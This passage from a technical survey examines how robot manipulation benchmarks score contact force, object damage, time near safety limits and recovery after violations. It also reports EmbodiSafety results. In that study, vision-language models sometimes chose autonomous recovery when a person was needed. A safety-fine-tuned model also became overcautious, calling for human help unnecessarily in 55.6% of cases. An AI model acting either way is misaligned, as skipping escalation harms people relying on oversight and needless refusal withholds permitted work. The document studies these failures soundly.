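$$\text{SASR}(\lambda) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}(\text{trial } i \text{ is a safe success})\,\exp\left(-\lambda\,\frac{C_i}{T_i}\right).$$

Here $C_i$ is the cost that trial $i$ accumulates by coming close to limits, $T_i$ is its length in steps, and $\lambda$ is the weight on that cost. With $\lambda = 1$, OpenVLA-OFT scores 0.35, RDT 0.22, Diffusion Policy 0.16 and ACT 0.12. Their plain safe-success rates are 0.42, 0.30, 0.24 and 0.20, so the adjustment leaves the order unchanged.

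The choice of the cost weight $\lambda$ can change which policy scores higher. Suppose one policy succeeds safely in 50% of trials at a cost of 0.5 per step, and another in 40% at a cost of 0.1. The first scores higher if $\lambda$ is below 0.56 and the second if it is above, and no experiment determines the right value. Dividing the cost by the trial length $T_i$ also rewards waiting. A robot that passes close to a hot pan and then stands still until its trial is twice as long halves its cost per step, even though it came just as close to the pan.

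Unsafe successes, safe failures and unsafe failures all score zero. RDT ended 26% of its trials in unsafe failure, but its score would still be 0.22 if those had been harmless failures. An overall score also hides differences between hazards. ACT scores 0.20 on tasks with a required order of steps and 0.07 on tasks involving heat and powered appliances. Lyu and colleagues treat the score as secondary and base their main analysis on the four outcomes and the separate costs.

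Zhang and colleagues' force-constrained success rate has a similar limitation. We can't tell from this combined rate alone whether a rise from 9.86% to 17.29% came from fewer stops for excess force, better task performance, or both. Zhang and colleagues also report that force violations fell and that the remaining failures were mostly slips and small misalignments.

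## Adding up force and damage over a trial

A limit on peak force treats a policy that hits a shelf once the same as one that hits it fifty times. Some benchmarks therefore keep a running total of force, cost or damage over the whole trial. Depending on what it adds up, the total can penalise a long, gentle wipe more than a short, hard push.

### A ceiling on summed force

In *ManiSkill-HAB*, a one-armed robot on wheels picks up and places household objects and opens and closes a fridge and a drawer. The benchmark adds up the robot's collision force $F_i$ at every step $i$:

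$$C_{[0:t]} = \sum_{i=0}^{t} F_i.$$

A trial fails if this total exceeds 5,000 newtons for picking up an object, 7,500 for placing one, or 10,000 for opening or closing. The total is in newtons because the forces are added without multiplying each by the length of its step. The benchmark reimplements an older one from the Habitat simulator, and AI Habitat's documentation for its *RobotForce* class also gives accumulated force in newtons.

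Each of these tasks lasts 200 steps, so the ceilings allow an average of 25, 37.5 and 50 newtons per step. The ceilings reward low average force and finishing early, but they barely limit the force in any single step. A robot could hit a table with 4,900 newtons for one step and still pass the picking task, provided it touched almost nothing else.

The ceiling has a large effect on the results. In the benchmark's tidying task, policies each trained on one object picked it up in 82% of trials, and 68% of their failures came from exceeding the ceiling. In 8% of all trials, the robot picked up the object and then exceeded the ceiling. The main success rate still counts those trials as successes, because the robot only has to meet the goal at some point.

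*ManiSkill-HAB* also trained imitation policies on demonstrations from these policies, keeping only trials that stayed under the ceiling. The imitation policies still exceeded the ceiling in 28% of tidying trials, compared with 21% for the policies they learned from.

A stricter test lowered the limit on force summed over steps to 1,400 newtons, and success at picking and placing fell by 5 to 20%, depending on the task. The 1,400-newton limit comes from a 2003 paper on limiting forces at crushing points, but a crushing limit normally applies to the force at one moment. At 20 steps a second, a robot resting its arm on a table with 10 newtons of force would reach the summed limit in seven seconds.

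### Means, squares and smoothness

Dividing the total by the number of steps gives the mean force over the trial, which a robot can lower by waiting. *Tacinf* (2026), a system for simulating touch sensing, instead averages only over readings taken during contact:

$$\bar F_{\text{contact}} = \frac{\sum_i |F_i|}{\sum_i \mathbf{1}(|F_i| > 0)}.$$

If the mean force is taken only over time in contact, a robot can't lower it by waiting, but it can lower it by adding light contact. A robot that presses with 100 newtons for one second has a mean of 100 newtons. If it then rests its hand on the counter with 5 newtons for nine seconds, the mean drops to 14.5 newtons. *Tacinf* also reports the mean of the highest 5% of readings, which gives more weight to hard contact without depending on a single reading.

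Schempp, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *QBIT*, a benchmark for inserting pegs and plugs, measure what they call force energy:

$$E = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=0}^{N} |F(n)|^2.$$

$E$ is called cumulative force, but its formula gives the mean squared force, in newtons squared, so it is neither a total nor an energy. Squaring makes hard contact count for much more than light contact. $E$ is calculated once along the direction of insertion and once for the sideways directions. This is a simple way to separate useful force from the rest, because a peg needs some push to enter a tight hole, while sideways force mostly indicates misalignment.

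Their other measure, force smoothness, is the standard deviation of the force's rate of change $\dot F$, where $\mu$ is the mean rate:

$$S = \sqrt{\frac{\sum(\dot F - \mu)^2}{N}}.$$

It rewards steadiness at any level. A constant 300-newton press scores a perfect zero.

The table shows these measures for three invented trials with 20 readings a second. In two of them, the robot wipes a surface with a steady force of 20 newtons, for 10 seconds in one and 15 in the other. The remaining trial lasts 10 seconds, and its only contact is a 400-newton push lasting 0.4 seconds.

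| Measure | Wipe, 10 s | Wipe, 15 s | Hard push, 0.4 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of readings | 4,000 N | 6,000 N | 3,200 N |
| Mean over the trial | 20 N | 20 N | 16 N |
| Mean during contact | 20 N | 20 N | 400 N |
| Mean of the highest 5% | 20 N | 20 N | 320 N |
| Force energy | 400 N² | 400 N² | 6,400 N² |
| Force smoothness | 0 | 0 | about 800 N/s |
| Integral of force above 50 N | 0 | 0 | 140 N·s |

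With a ceiling of 5,000 newtons, only the 15-second wipe fails. The mean over the trial also makes the hard push look gentlest.

Schempp and colleagues tested three methods on a real arm with a force sensor, with 100 insertions each. They rescaled every measure so that the best method scores close to 1. For sideways force energy, a force-controlled method scored 0.9999, a learned method called InsertionNet 0.7481, and a position-controlled method that ignores force 0.0002. The force-controlled and position-controlled methods scored almost the same on completion time (0.8375 and 0.8395), so the gentler method was hardly slower. The rescaled scores don't show the differences in newtons, though. The comparison also includes only successful insertions, so attempts that fail because the peg jams don't lower a method's force scores.

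### Cost that starts before the limit

The cumulative cost of Lyu and colleagues ignores contact that is well within the limits. Each hazard $k$ has a safety margin $q_k$ and a warning band of width $\epsilon_k$ just inside its limit. The cost at one step and the total over a trial are

$$c_k(s_t) = g_k\big(\max(0,\ \epsilon_k - q_k(s_t))\big), \qquad CC = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, c_k(s_t),$$

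where $g_k$ is a function that never decreases as the robot goes deeper into the band, and $w_k$ is the weight on that hazard.

For contact with a force limit $L$, the input to $g_k$ is the force above $L - \epsilon_k$. Suppose the limit is 40 newtons, the warning band $\epsilon_k$ is 10 newtons wide and $g_k$ leaves its input unchanged. A force of 25 newtons adds no penalty, 35 newtons adds 5 per step, and 50 newtons adds 20 per step. The robot minimizes its total penalty by staying out of the warning band around every limit and leaving quickly when it enters one.

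The total adds newtons of excess force to metres of missing clearance, so the weights determine how much excess force is as bad as a given shortfall in clearance. Lyu and colleagues don't give the values of the weights or the exact form of $g_k$, so their formulas alone aren't enough to reproduce the scores.

The normalised cost, averaged over trials, was 0.18 for OpenVLA-OFT, 0.29 for RDT, 0.34 for Diffusion Policy and 0.39 for ACT. The four rank in the same order on safe success. On the tasks with force limits, OpenVLA-OFT scored 0.17 and ACT 0.40. Both had their highest costs on tasks involving heat and powered appliances, at 0.26 and 0.54.

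### How OopsieVerse calculates damage

Balaji and colleagues convert force into damage to particular objects. At each physics step, their software reads the contact forces $\mathbf{f}_k$ on each rigid part of an object, and the direction $\hat{\mathbf{a}}$ in which that part is accelerating. It splits every force into a component along the acceleration and a component across it, and adds up the sizes:

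$$F_\parallel = \sum_k |\mathbf{f}_k\cdot\hat{\mathbf{a}}|, \qquad F_\perp = \sum_k \big|\mathbf{f}_k - (\mathbf{f}_k\cdot\hat{\mathbf{a}})\,\hat{\mathbf{a}}\big|.$$

The first sum is meant to capture blows and drops, which change an object's motion, and the second is meant to capture squeezing and leaning. The model adds the magnitudes of forces, so the forces from two fingers crushing a cup from opposite sides don't cancel as they would in an impulse.

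The two sums combine into a weighted load, and damage is proportional to the load above a threshold $\mathcal{E}$:

$$\varepsilon = \alpha F_\parallel + \beta F_\perp, \qquad d = \Lambda\,\max(\varepsilon - \mathcal{E},\ 0).$$

The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how sensitive the object is to blows and to squeezing, and $\Lambda$ sets how much health it loses per newton of excess. Health starts at 100, and the software subtracts $d$ at every step until health reaches 0. An object's health is that of its most damaged part. In one of the benchmark's two simulators, heat and spilled liquid also reduce health.

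Suppose a mug has $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0.5$, a threshold of 50 newtons and $\Lambda = 0.2$. The robot sets it down hard, and for one step the counter pushes up on it with 120 newtons. The mug is slowing down as it descends, so its acceleration also points up and the full 120 newtons count as load. This is 70 newtons above the threshold, so the mug loses 14 points.

The robot then lifts the mug, squeezing it with 60 newtons from each side. These 120 newtons act perpendicular to the acceleration, so they are counted at half their value. Ignoring the few newtons of friction that lift the mug, the load is 60 newtons and the mug loses 2 health points per step. After ten steps its health is 66. At 40 newtons per finger, the load would stay below the threshold and the robot could hold the mug indefinitely without damaging it.

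The published settings for a plate have the same weights and threshold as those for this mug, but $\Lambda$ is 10. The blow would do 700 points of damage and break the plate at once. For a wineglass $\Lambda$ is 100, so a single newton above the threshold destroys it in one step. With settings like these, the model is in effect a limit on peak load, and damage accumulates gradually only for sturdier objects.

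### Damage in simulated trials

Balaji and colleagues ran GR00T, a VLA model from Nvidia, without training it further on their tasks. They counted a completed trial as safe only if nothing took any damage.

| Task | Completed | Completed safely | Average health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a microwave door | 92% | 4% | 34 |
| Open a cabinet door | 92% | 32% | 51 |
| Turn on a microwave | 92% | 12% | 41 |
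| Move an item from counter to microwave | 20% | 20% | 29 |
| Ignite wood | 60% | 0% | 8 |

The paper describes 30 trials per task, but every percentage is a multiple of 4, which fits 25 trials better. If there were 25, GR00T opened the microwave door 23 times and did so safely once. The average health of 34 suggests that most of the damage was more than minor, but the health score depends heavily on the settings. The microwave's threshold is 100 newtons and its $\Lambda$ is 1, so a load of 110 newtons destroys it in ten steps. In the task of moving an item to the microwave, every trial GR00T completed was safe, but average health was only 29, so the damage happened in the failed trials.

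For a countertop-wiping task, the team trained an imitation policy on all their human demonstrations, both careful and careless. The policy completed 100% of trials, but only 35% safely, meaning that health stayed above 95. Only the robot can be damaged in this task, so the 35% measures how often it avoided straining itself too much. A robot that scratched the countertop without straining its own arm would still count as safe.

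Damage can also serve as a training signal. A policy trained to place a plate, with a reward for reaching the target, learned to drop the plate because that was quickest, and almost none of its trials were safe. When training included a penalty for damage, more than 80% of trials were safe.

### A test on a real arm

The team also moved two kinds of policy from simulation to a real Franka Panda arm. One had learned from demonstrations by people who couldn't see the health scores, and the other from demonstrations in which every object's health stayed at 95 or above. Each ran 10 trials of shelving a cereal box and 10 of pouring water.

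| Training data | Completed | Completed safely | Unsafe behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No health feedback | 70% | 5% | 75% |
| Filtered by health | 75% | 65% | 15% |

The difference in unsafe behaviour, 15 of 20 trials against 3 of 20, is unlikely to be due to chance. The 95% Wilson intervals are 53 to 89% and 5 to 36%.

Health scores don't exist on hardware, so the researchers judged damage by eye, looking for toppled fragile objects, water on a laptop and other visible harm. A hard squeeze that left no mark would have counted as safe. The test therefore supports the claim that filtering by simulated damage produces more careful policies, but it doesn't check whether the model's thresholds match the forces that break real objects. Half the trials involved pouring, where the main hazard was water rather than force.

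### Parameters set by hand

Someone has to choose four mechanical damage numbers for each object, which Balaji and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. They suggest starting from a similar object's values and adjusting them. Some of their values are hard to explain physically. The threshold is 15 newtons for both a beer bottle and a wineglass, but 50 for a wine bottle and 150 for a coffee cup.

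Force limits can also come from recorded demonstrations. *BOKBO (Best of K Bad Options)* (2026), a paper on when a policy should decline to act, replays 50 expert demonstrations of each of ten LIBERO tasks and records the peak force in each. The limit for a task is 10 newtons above the 99th percentile of those peaks, or 50 newtons if that is higher. This avoids guessing, but with only 50 demonstrations the 99th percentile is close to the highest peak, so one clumsy demonstration can raise the limit. Comparing a robot with this limit also only shows whether it is rougher than a person, who may press harder than necessary.

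The split into $F_\parallel$ and $F_\perp$ is undefined for an object at rest, which has no direction of acceleration, so tiny numerical movements could decide whether a steady squeeze counts as a blow. Even when the two components have equal weights, the load from a single force is up to 41% higher when the force acts at 45 degrees to the acceleration than when it acts along it.

### Step length and trial length

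The damage formula has no time factor. If the simulator's steps were half as long, the ten damaging steps of the squeeze on the mug would become twenty. Unless $\Lambda$ were also halved, the damage would double from 20 points to 40, even though the squeeze was physically the same. As with summed force, multiplying each term by the step length $\Delta t$ fixes this, and $\Lambda$ then becomes health lost per newton-second.

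Long tasks accumulate more contact even when the measure is integrated over time. According to ManiSkill's documentation page *External Benchmarks/Tasks*, the full household tasks in ManiSkill-HAB last 1,200 to 2,000 steps. A single ceiling of 5,000 newtons over 2,000 steps would allow an average of only 2.5 newtons per step. ManiSkill-HAB avoids this by setting a separate ceiling for each picking, placing, opening or closing stage.

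*SafeManip* (2026), a benchmark of safety rules that apply over time, divides the number of violations by the number of events that triggered a rule, such as the start of a grasp or the release of an object. A task with twenty grasps then doesn't look worse than a task with two just because it has more grasps. But a robot can lower this rate by making unnecessary grasps. If it makes two violations in four grasps, adding four grasps without a violation lowers the rate from 50% to 25%.

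Dividing the total by the trial's length gives a rate, which is fairer for comparing how roughly two policies handle tasks of different lengths. The total is the better measure for judging whether a plate survives, because the plate doesn't recover while the robot waits. Reporting the total, the trial's duration and the time in contact lets a reader use the total or calculate a rate over either time.

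### Necessary and unnecessary contact

A plain sum also penalizes the robot for contact that the task requires. Counting only the force above a limit removes most of the gentle contact from the total. *Force-Modulated Dexterity* (2026) does this on real robot hands by averaging the force in excess of a limit. The limit depends on the task and is 3 newtons at the fingertips for picking up a card.

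A single force limit may still not suit every contact. In Mensah and Kress-Gazit's stove trials, nearly every success exceeded 140 newtons, always while a finger pressed the button. A limit high enough to allow that press would also allow a forearm to lean on the counter with 100 newtons. Separating contacts by role solves this by letting the integral of force above a limit use a different limit for each role.

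Suppose a finger presses the button with 150 newtons for half a second while the forearm leans on the counter with 40 newtons for two seconds. Adding up all the force over time gives 155 newton-seconds, about half of it from the button. If we count only force above a limit of 140 newtons for the button and zero for the forearm, the button contributes 5 newton-seconds and the forearm 80, so most of the excess comes from contact that was unnecessary for the task.

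This requires a log that identifies which bodies are touching, which Fan and colleagues had for furniture on RoboCasa-365 but not on LIBERO.

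## Time under unsafe margins, and recovery after a violation

The same cumulative cost can come from one bad moment or from a long spell close to a hazard. To separate the two, Lyu and colleagues also count the steps in each trial that the robot spends near or beyond a limit. That count doesn't measure what the robot does after it exceeds a limit, and few benchmarks do.

### Safe, warning and violation

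The benchmark's cumulative cost starts to build up in a warning band of width $\epsilon_k$ just inside each limit. Each step of a trial falls into one of three zones based on the same band. For hazard $k$, a robot in state $s_t$ is safe when its margin $q_k(s_t)$ is at least $\epsilon_k$, in the warning zone when the margin is at least zero but less than $\epsilon_k$, and in violation when the margin is negative.

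For heat, the margin is the distance to the hot region minus the smallest safe distance, and for a spatial boundary it is the clearance minus the smallest allowed gap. A required order of steps also has a margin, although it is hard to say what it would mean to nearly break the order.

Risk exposure time is the number of steps outside the safe zone, either for one hazard or for any of them:

$$\text{RET}_k = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbf{1}[q_k(s_t) < \epsilon_k], \qquad \text{RET} = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbf{1}[\exists k: q_k(s_t) < \epsilon_k].$$

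Both formulas count a step in the warning zone the same as a step in violation. Pressing for a second at 1 newton below the limit gives the same exposure as pressing for a second at 100 newtons above it, so it helps to report the time in each zone separately.

Exposure time also depends on the width of the warning zone. If the limit is 40 newtons and a robot presses with 32 newtons for 5 seconds, the exposure is 5 seconds with a 10-newton warning zone and zero with a 5-newton zone. In their comparison of safety benchmarks, Fan and colleagues list this benchmark's thresholds as unspecified, so its exposure figures are hard to translate into newtons or centimetres.

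### A pot lifted near a heat source

In one trial that Lyu and colleagues examine in detail, a robot lifts a pot and completes the task, but its arm drifts towards a heat source on the way.

| Hazard | Share of the trial in the warning or violation zone | Broke the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Force | about 5% | No |
| Heat | about 40% | No |
| Spatial boundary | about 60% | Yes |
| Any of these | about 62% | Yes |

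The three shares add up to 105%, but the robot was near at least one limit for only 62% of the trial, so it must have been close to the heat source and the boundary at the same time for at least 38% of the trial. The one violation was brief and happened near the middle. A log of violations would include only that event and leave out the time spent near the heat source.

Lyu and colleagues conclude that the main risk in this trial was prolonged exposure. That is convincing for heat, because a plastic handle gets hotter the longer it stays near a stove. It is less clear for the boundary. Staying near a table edge longer makes it more likely that a control error will cause a collision, but if no error occurs, the extra time does no additional harm.

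They report exposure for this trial only and rank the models by cumulative cost, which they consider a more stable basis for comparison. The trial shows that exposure can capture something a count of violations does not, but it is still unknown whether exposure would rank policies differently.

### How long violations last

Fan and colleagues measured durations in all 22,500 stored trials. They counted only steps with a negative margin and used no warning zone. Each row of the table covers only the trials that broke that row's limit.

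| Limit | Benchmark | Median share of the trial in violation | 90th percentile | Median longest run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Force at any contact | LIBERO | 0.8% | 16.7% | 0.05 s |
| | RoboCasa-365 | 1.6% | 9.1% | 0.2 s |
| Movement of another object | LIBERO | 31.1% | 79.6% | 2.1 s |
| | RoboCasa-365 | 19.6% | 98.2% | 2.35 s |
| Tilt of a carried object | LIBERO | 7.1% | 18.8% | 1.2 s |
| | RoboCasa-365 | 17.0% | 37.2% | 2.85 s |
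| Arm touching itself | LIBERO | 5.4% | 31.2% | 1.0 s |
| | RoboCasa-365 | 2.4% | 28.1% | 0.4 s |

The typical force violation lasts one control step on LIBERO and four on RoboCasa-365. Fan and colleagues conclude that a violation's size matters more than its duration, which holds for the median trial but not for every trial. In about 175 LIBERO trials, a tenth of those that exceeded the force limit, the force was above 200 newtons for at least a sixth of the trial. The robots in these trials were leaning or squeezing rather than knocking into things, and peak force alone would not distinguish these trials from the other violations.

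For moved objects, exposure time mostly reflects when the push happened. The limit applies to the object's distance from its starting place, so the margin stays negative until something moves the object back. A jar nudged 6 millimetres early in a trial can be in violation for 90% of it, while a jar knocked off the table near the end may be in violation for only 10%. Exposure time suits tilt better, because a cup can keep spilling for as long as it leans.

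### Where exposure time is useful

A warning zone is most useful if the robot spends some time in it before the violation. Fan and colleagues found that the force margin shrinks very little before a force violation. This is because force rises very quickly in an impact. In the earlier example of a 500-newton impact on a hard surface, it climbs from 150 to 200 newtons in about a tenth of a millisecond, which is too fast for the force margin to give warning. Clearance can give warning, because a hand approaching the same surface at half a metre per second takes 100 milliseconds, or two control steps, to cross a 5-centimetre clearance zone.

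A benchmark that reports time at low clearance should also report speed. Suppose a robot's path runs past a wineglass, with 20 centimetres of it inside the warning zone. At 0.1 metres per second the robot spends 2 seconds there, and at 0.5 metres per second it spends 0.4 seconds. The slow pass has five times the exposure, but the fast one has 25 times the kinetic energy if the arm hits the glass. The slow pass is therefore probably the more careful choice near a glass, although it is worse near a hot pan, where the robot is exposed to heat for longer.

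Reporting time in violation in seconds, as well as a share of the trial, keeps longer trials from being mistaken for shorter violations. In *SafeManip*, violations per triggering event (such as the start of a grasp) rose from about 0.03 on single-skill tasks to about 0.075 on long ones in RoboCasa-365, while the share of the trial spent in violation per event fell. Some of that fall would occur even if violations lasted just as long, because one second is 10% of a 10-second trial and 1% of a 100-second trial.

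Exposure time is most informative about heat, tilt and sustained pressing, and about clearance when speeds are similar. For impacts, it adds little information beyond peak force, particularly when data are logged at 20 hertz.

### Monitors that latch

After a robot hits a shelf, it can back off, keep pushing or hit the shelf again. Many safety scores are the same in all three cases.

In ManiGuard, Peng and colleagues monitor each rule with a small state machine that changes state as the facts about the scene change. When the robot breaks the rule, the monitor enters a reject state that has no exit, which is called latching. Latching correctly records whether the robot ever broke the rule, but every later step is also labeled a violation. Adding up the labels therefore gives the time since the first violation, not the time spent in violation.

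The severity index of Fan and colleagues has a related limitation, because a second blow changes the index only if it is worse than the first. But their stored traces include the later steps, so anyone with those traces could calculate recovery without running new trials.

*SafeManip* lets its monitors leave the reject state after a violation, using a second formula in each rule that describes recovery. When a grasp becomes unstable, for example, the monitor records a violation and waits until the robot has regained a safe grasp and released the object. It then resets and can record another violation.

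On RoboCasa-365, trials that violated the collision and contact rule at least once averaged between 3.1 and 4.5 violations, whereas a latching monitor would have recorded one. In most other categories, the average was exactly one. Failed trials also contained more triggering events than successful trials of similar complexity, but those events covered fewer of the safety rules, which is consistent with a robot repeatedly retrying and bumping into things without making progress. These figures count events and time steps but do not measure force, so they do not show whether later contacts were gentler than the first.

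One *SafeManip* rule requires the robot to recover after a moving door or drawer hits something. The robot must retract and return the door or drawer to a safe state, for instance by reopening a door that closed on an obstacle. The rule's formula requires this "eventually", which in this logic means at any time before the trial ends. The software adds time limits to some conditions, but under the formula alone, a robot could push on a jammed drawer for twenty seconds, then retract, and still comply.

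### Recovery as later task success

Research on failure recovery has mostly developed separately from research on contact. *CARE* (2026) notes that most manipulation benchmarks start from a prepared state and offer little way to test recovery from a failure partway through a task. Several newer benchmarks start from a failure instead.

The largest of these is *LIBERO-RECOVER*, which is built on LIBERO. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran six policies on the original tasks and used a vision-language model to find the moment in each video where the attempt went wrong. They took the robot and object positions at that moment from the simulator, which gave them 2,178 starting points at four levels of difficulty. At the easiest level, the robot only has to repeat a missed grasp. At the second, it must adjust to an object that has shifted slightly. At the third, it must restore an object it has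 displaced, and at the hardest, it must clear away something that now blocks the task.

Policies that score near the maximum on LIBERO do badly here. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 94.5 to 98.4% of ordinary trials, depending on the suite, but in only 15.6 to 32.6% of trials that started from a failure. At the hardest level, no policy exceeded 12.4% in any suite. Liu and colleagues also observed that policies without recovery skills tend to repeat the failed action, often with worse consequences each time.

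Recovery improved when policies received new images more often. Most of these policies issue actions in batches, called chunks, and recovery rates fell as the chunk grew from 4 actions to 32. At 20 actions a second, a 4-action chunk lasts 0.2 seconds and a 32-action chunk lasts 1.6 seconds. If an impact occurs early in a long chunk, the arm may keep pushing for more than a second before the policy receives another image. That would affect contact as well as task success, but the experiment measured only task success.

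In this benchmark, a failure is a change that prevents the current plan from completing the task, and recovery means that the robot completes the task anyway. Hitting the shelf with a bottle is therefore not a failure if the bottle ends up upright, and a robot that rams an obstruction out of the way with 300 newtons has recovered if it then completes the task. None of the three published metrics (recovery rate, loss of performance after a failure, and consistency of recovery across scenarios) includes force.

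Other studies score recovery in different ways:

| Study | What it scores | Result or method |
|---|---|---|
| *LIBERO-RECOVER* | Task success from a failed state | At most 56.9% at the easiest level |
| *AgentRoboCritic* | Failed actions later put right | 37.7% within 10 actions, 63.7% by the end |
| *SO-101* study | Recovery opportunities that the robot used | 3.2 to 30.8%, depending on the policy |
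| *RePO-VLA* | Task success after a confirmed adverse state | Failures induced on purpose |
| *Recova* | Task outcome, recovery and human intervention | Also tracks help from people |

*AgentRoboCritic* (2026) comes closest to measuring recovery time, although it counts actions instead of seconds. Its figures are averages over 12 benchmarks, and reviewers identified the recoveries from saved images and the agents' stated intentions. A second reader checked 24 failures and agreed with the first reading in 21 cases on whether a recovery had occurred. *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101* (2026) used a real low-cost arm and small samples. ACT's recovery rate of 6.5% is 2 recoveries out of 31, with a 95% Wilson interval of about 2 to 21%.

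The benchmark in *RePO-VLA* (2026) confirms that the robot is in a bad state before the recovery phase starts, so a policy can't score well by avoiding the failure. *Recova* (2026) tracks human help separately, which matters because a robot freed by a person has not recovered on its own.

None of these recovery scores includes the force of contacts after a failure. *SafeManip* counts contacts after the first violation but does not measure their force. In their survey, Kim and colleagues also describe evaluation as fragmented, with recovery and contact quality treated separately.

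### A candidate measure

A combined measure can be built from existing work. *An STL-based Formulation of Resilience in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022) defines a system as resilient if it returns within its limits by a deadline $\alpha$ and then stays there for at least a time $\beta$. A rule that only requires recovery "eventually" omits the second condition. A follow-up paper, *An STL-based Approach to Resilient Control for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022), reports a pair of results, which are how early the system recovered and how much longer than required it stayed within its limits.

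The following measure is a construction from these definitions and the contact quantities above, not an established metric. Let $t_0$ be the time of the first violation and $\rho(t)$ the safety margin. The margin is restored at the earliest time from which it stays non-negative for $\beta$ seconds:

$$t_r = \min\{t > t_0 : \rho(u) \ge 0 \ \text{ for all } u \in [t,\, t+\beta]\}.$$

The recovery time is $t_r - t_0$. The peak force and the impulse at each contact $c$ then cover the rest of the trial, after a short allowance $\delta$ that keeps the original blow out of the calculation:

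$$F_{\text{after}} = \max_{t \ge t_0+\delta}\ \max_c |\mathbf{F}_c(t)|, \qquad J_{\text{after},c} = \left|\int_{t_0+\delta}^{T} \mathbf{F}_c(t)\,dt\right|.$$

The last part is the number of objects that the robot first disturbs after $t_0+\delta$.

Suppose the force limit is 200 newtons and two robots each knock a bottle against a shelf edge with 300 newtons for 50 milliseconds. Robot A withdraws, brushes the edge with 5 newtons from 0.1 to 0.3 seconds after the blow began, and finishes the task without touching the edge again. Robot B keeps pushing with 80 newtons until 0.4 seconds after the blow began. It then hits the edge again with 260 newtons for 50 milliseconds, which pushes a jar 3 centimetres along the shelf, before withdrawing and finishing the task. The trials run for 2 seconds after the first blow, with $\beta$ set to 0.5 seconds and $\delta$ to 0.1 seconds. For simplicity, each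 force is constant while it lasts and always points the same way.

| Measure | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Peak force in the trial | 300 N | 300 N |
| Severity of the force violation | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Longest run above 200 N | 50 ms | 50 ms |
| Total time above 200 N | 50 ms | 100 ms |
| Recovery time | 50 ms | 450 ms |
| Peak force afterwards | 5 N | 260 N |
| Impulse at the edge afterwards | 1 N·s | 37 N·s |
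| New objects disturbed | 0 | 1 |

The first three rows are the same for both robots. Robot B's recovery time depends on the half-second hold, because its force, like Robot A's, first fell below the limit after 50 milliseconds. With a deadline $\alpha$ of 0.2 seconds, the pair of values from the resilience papers would be (0.15, 1.45) for Robot A and (0.15, −0.15) for Robot B. Both recovered 0.15 seconds before the deadline, but Robot B exceeded the limit again 0.15 seconds too soon.

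The later peak also shows a second blow that stays within the limit, which recovery time would miss. If Robot B's second blow had been 190 newtons, within the limit, the robot's recovery time would have been 50 milliseconds, but its later peak would still have been 190 newtons.

Recovery can be measured only in trials with a violation, and at LIBERO's average rate of force violations, 200 trials would yield about 24 cases. Violations also differ between policies, so a policy that only ever slightly exceeds the limit will appear to recover well. LIBERO stops a trial as soon as the goal condition holds, which can cut off the half-second hold after a late violation. A robot that froze in mid-air after every violation would score very well, so reports of recovery should include the success rate.

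*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* notes that an immediate stop can be hazardous when a robot is carrying a load or is in contact with something. An arm that stops while pinning a hand to a table may keep pressing on it. A gripper that opens to relieve the force on a pot will drop it. Recovery should therefore require the robot to be back within every limit that applies to the task, not just the one it broke first.

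### Harm that the robot cannot undo

Even if the bottle breaks on the first blow, the force falls below 200 newtons within 50 milliseconds, so the measure above would show a quick recovery. Kim and colleagues count states from which the task cannot be recovered as safety failures, and a broken bottle is usually one of those.

*EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests vision-language models on this distinction. In 540 of its tasks, a model is given a short sequence of images and chooses how the robot should respond to a failure. Autonomous recovery is correct only if the failure has caused no irreversible harm and the robot has a workable remedy. If the damage is permanent or continuing, the correct choice is to call a person. Claude Opus 5.5 called a person in 22.2% of the cases that the robot could have handled and chose recovery in 5.7% of those that needed a person. The smaller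 Qwen3.5-35B-A3B chose recovery in 84.9% of the cases that needed a person.

Safety training can make a model call for human help too often. After Cui and colleagues fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on safety examples, it never chose recovery when a person was needed, but its rate of unnecessary calls for help rose from 7.1% to 55.6%. The test uses frames from generated videos and contains no contact data, so a glass with a hairline crack could look intact.

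A monitor for permanent harm, such as a broken glass, should latch, meaning that it never resets once triggered. A force monitor should reset once the robot has backed off. Some events need both kinds of monitor. If a cup tilts, spills water and comes upright again, its tilt margin is restored but the water is still on the counter. If anything has broken or spilled, a benchmark can mark the trial as unrecovered and still report the later forces, since dragging a gripper through broken glass does further harm.

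Most simulators model a glass as a rigid body that cannot break, so a benchmark has to infer the damage. OopsieVerse does this with a health score, which still reflects mechanical damage after the force ends.

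## How simulators compute contact force

A physics engine calculates the contact force on a simulated bottle instead of reading it from a sensor. It finds where shapes touch or overlap and computes the forces that keep them from passing through one another. Different engines give nearly the same total force for a steady push, but the peak force of a brief blow depends heavily on settings unrelated to how the robot moved.

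### From overlapping shapes to force

At each physics step, the engine checks which collision shapes are close enough to touch. These shapes are usually simpler than those rendered in the camera images. Wherever two collision shapes meet, the engine computes a contact point, a direction perpendicular to the surfaces, and the gap between them, which is negative if they overlap.

Two ideal rigid bodies can have a gap or a contact force between them, but never both. With friction and many contacts, it is very hard to compute forces that satisfy this rule exactly, so physics engines approximate it.

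MuJoCo, the engine behind LIBERO and RoboCasa-365, drops the strict rule and lets surfaces overlap slightly. According to its documentation, MuJoCo's *Computation*, each contact has a target acceleration like that of a damped spring:

$$a_{\text{ref}} = -b\,v - k\,r.$$

Here $r$ is the gap, $v$ is the rate at which it changes, $k$ sets the stiffness and $b$ the damping. A setting called impedance, $d$, lies between 0 and 1 and blends this target with the acceleration $a_0$ that the bodies would have without the contact. For a single simple contact, the result is

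$$a = d\,a_{\text{ref}} + (1-d)\,a_0.$$

With many contacts, the engine solves for all the forces together, within the limits of friction.

Modellers usually set $k$ and $b$ through a time constant and a damping ratio. The simulator Genesis uses the same convention, and Genesis' *Rigid constraint model* describes the time constant as roughly how long an overlap takes to disappear. MuJoCo's defaults, as Newton's *MuJoCo Integration* lists them, are a time constant of 0.02 seconds and a damping ratio of 1, which makes the overlap shrink without oscillating. (Newton is a simulator that can use MuJoCo as one of several solvers.)

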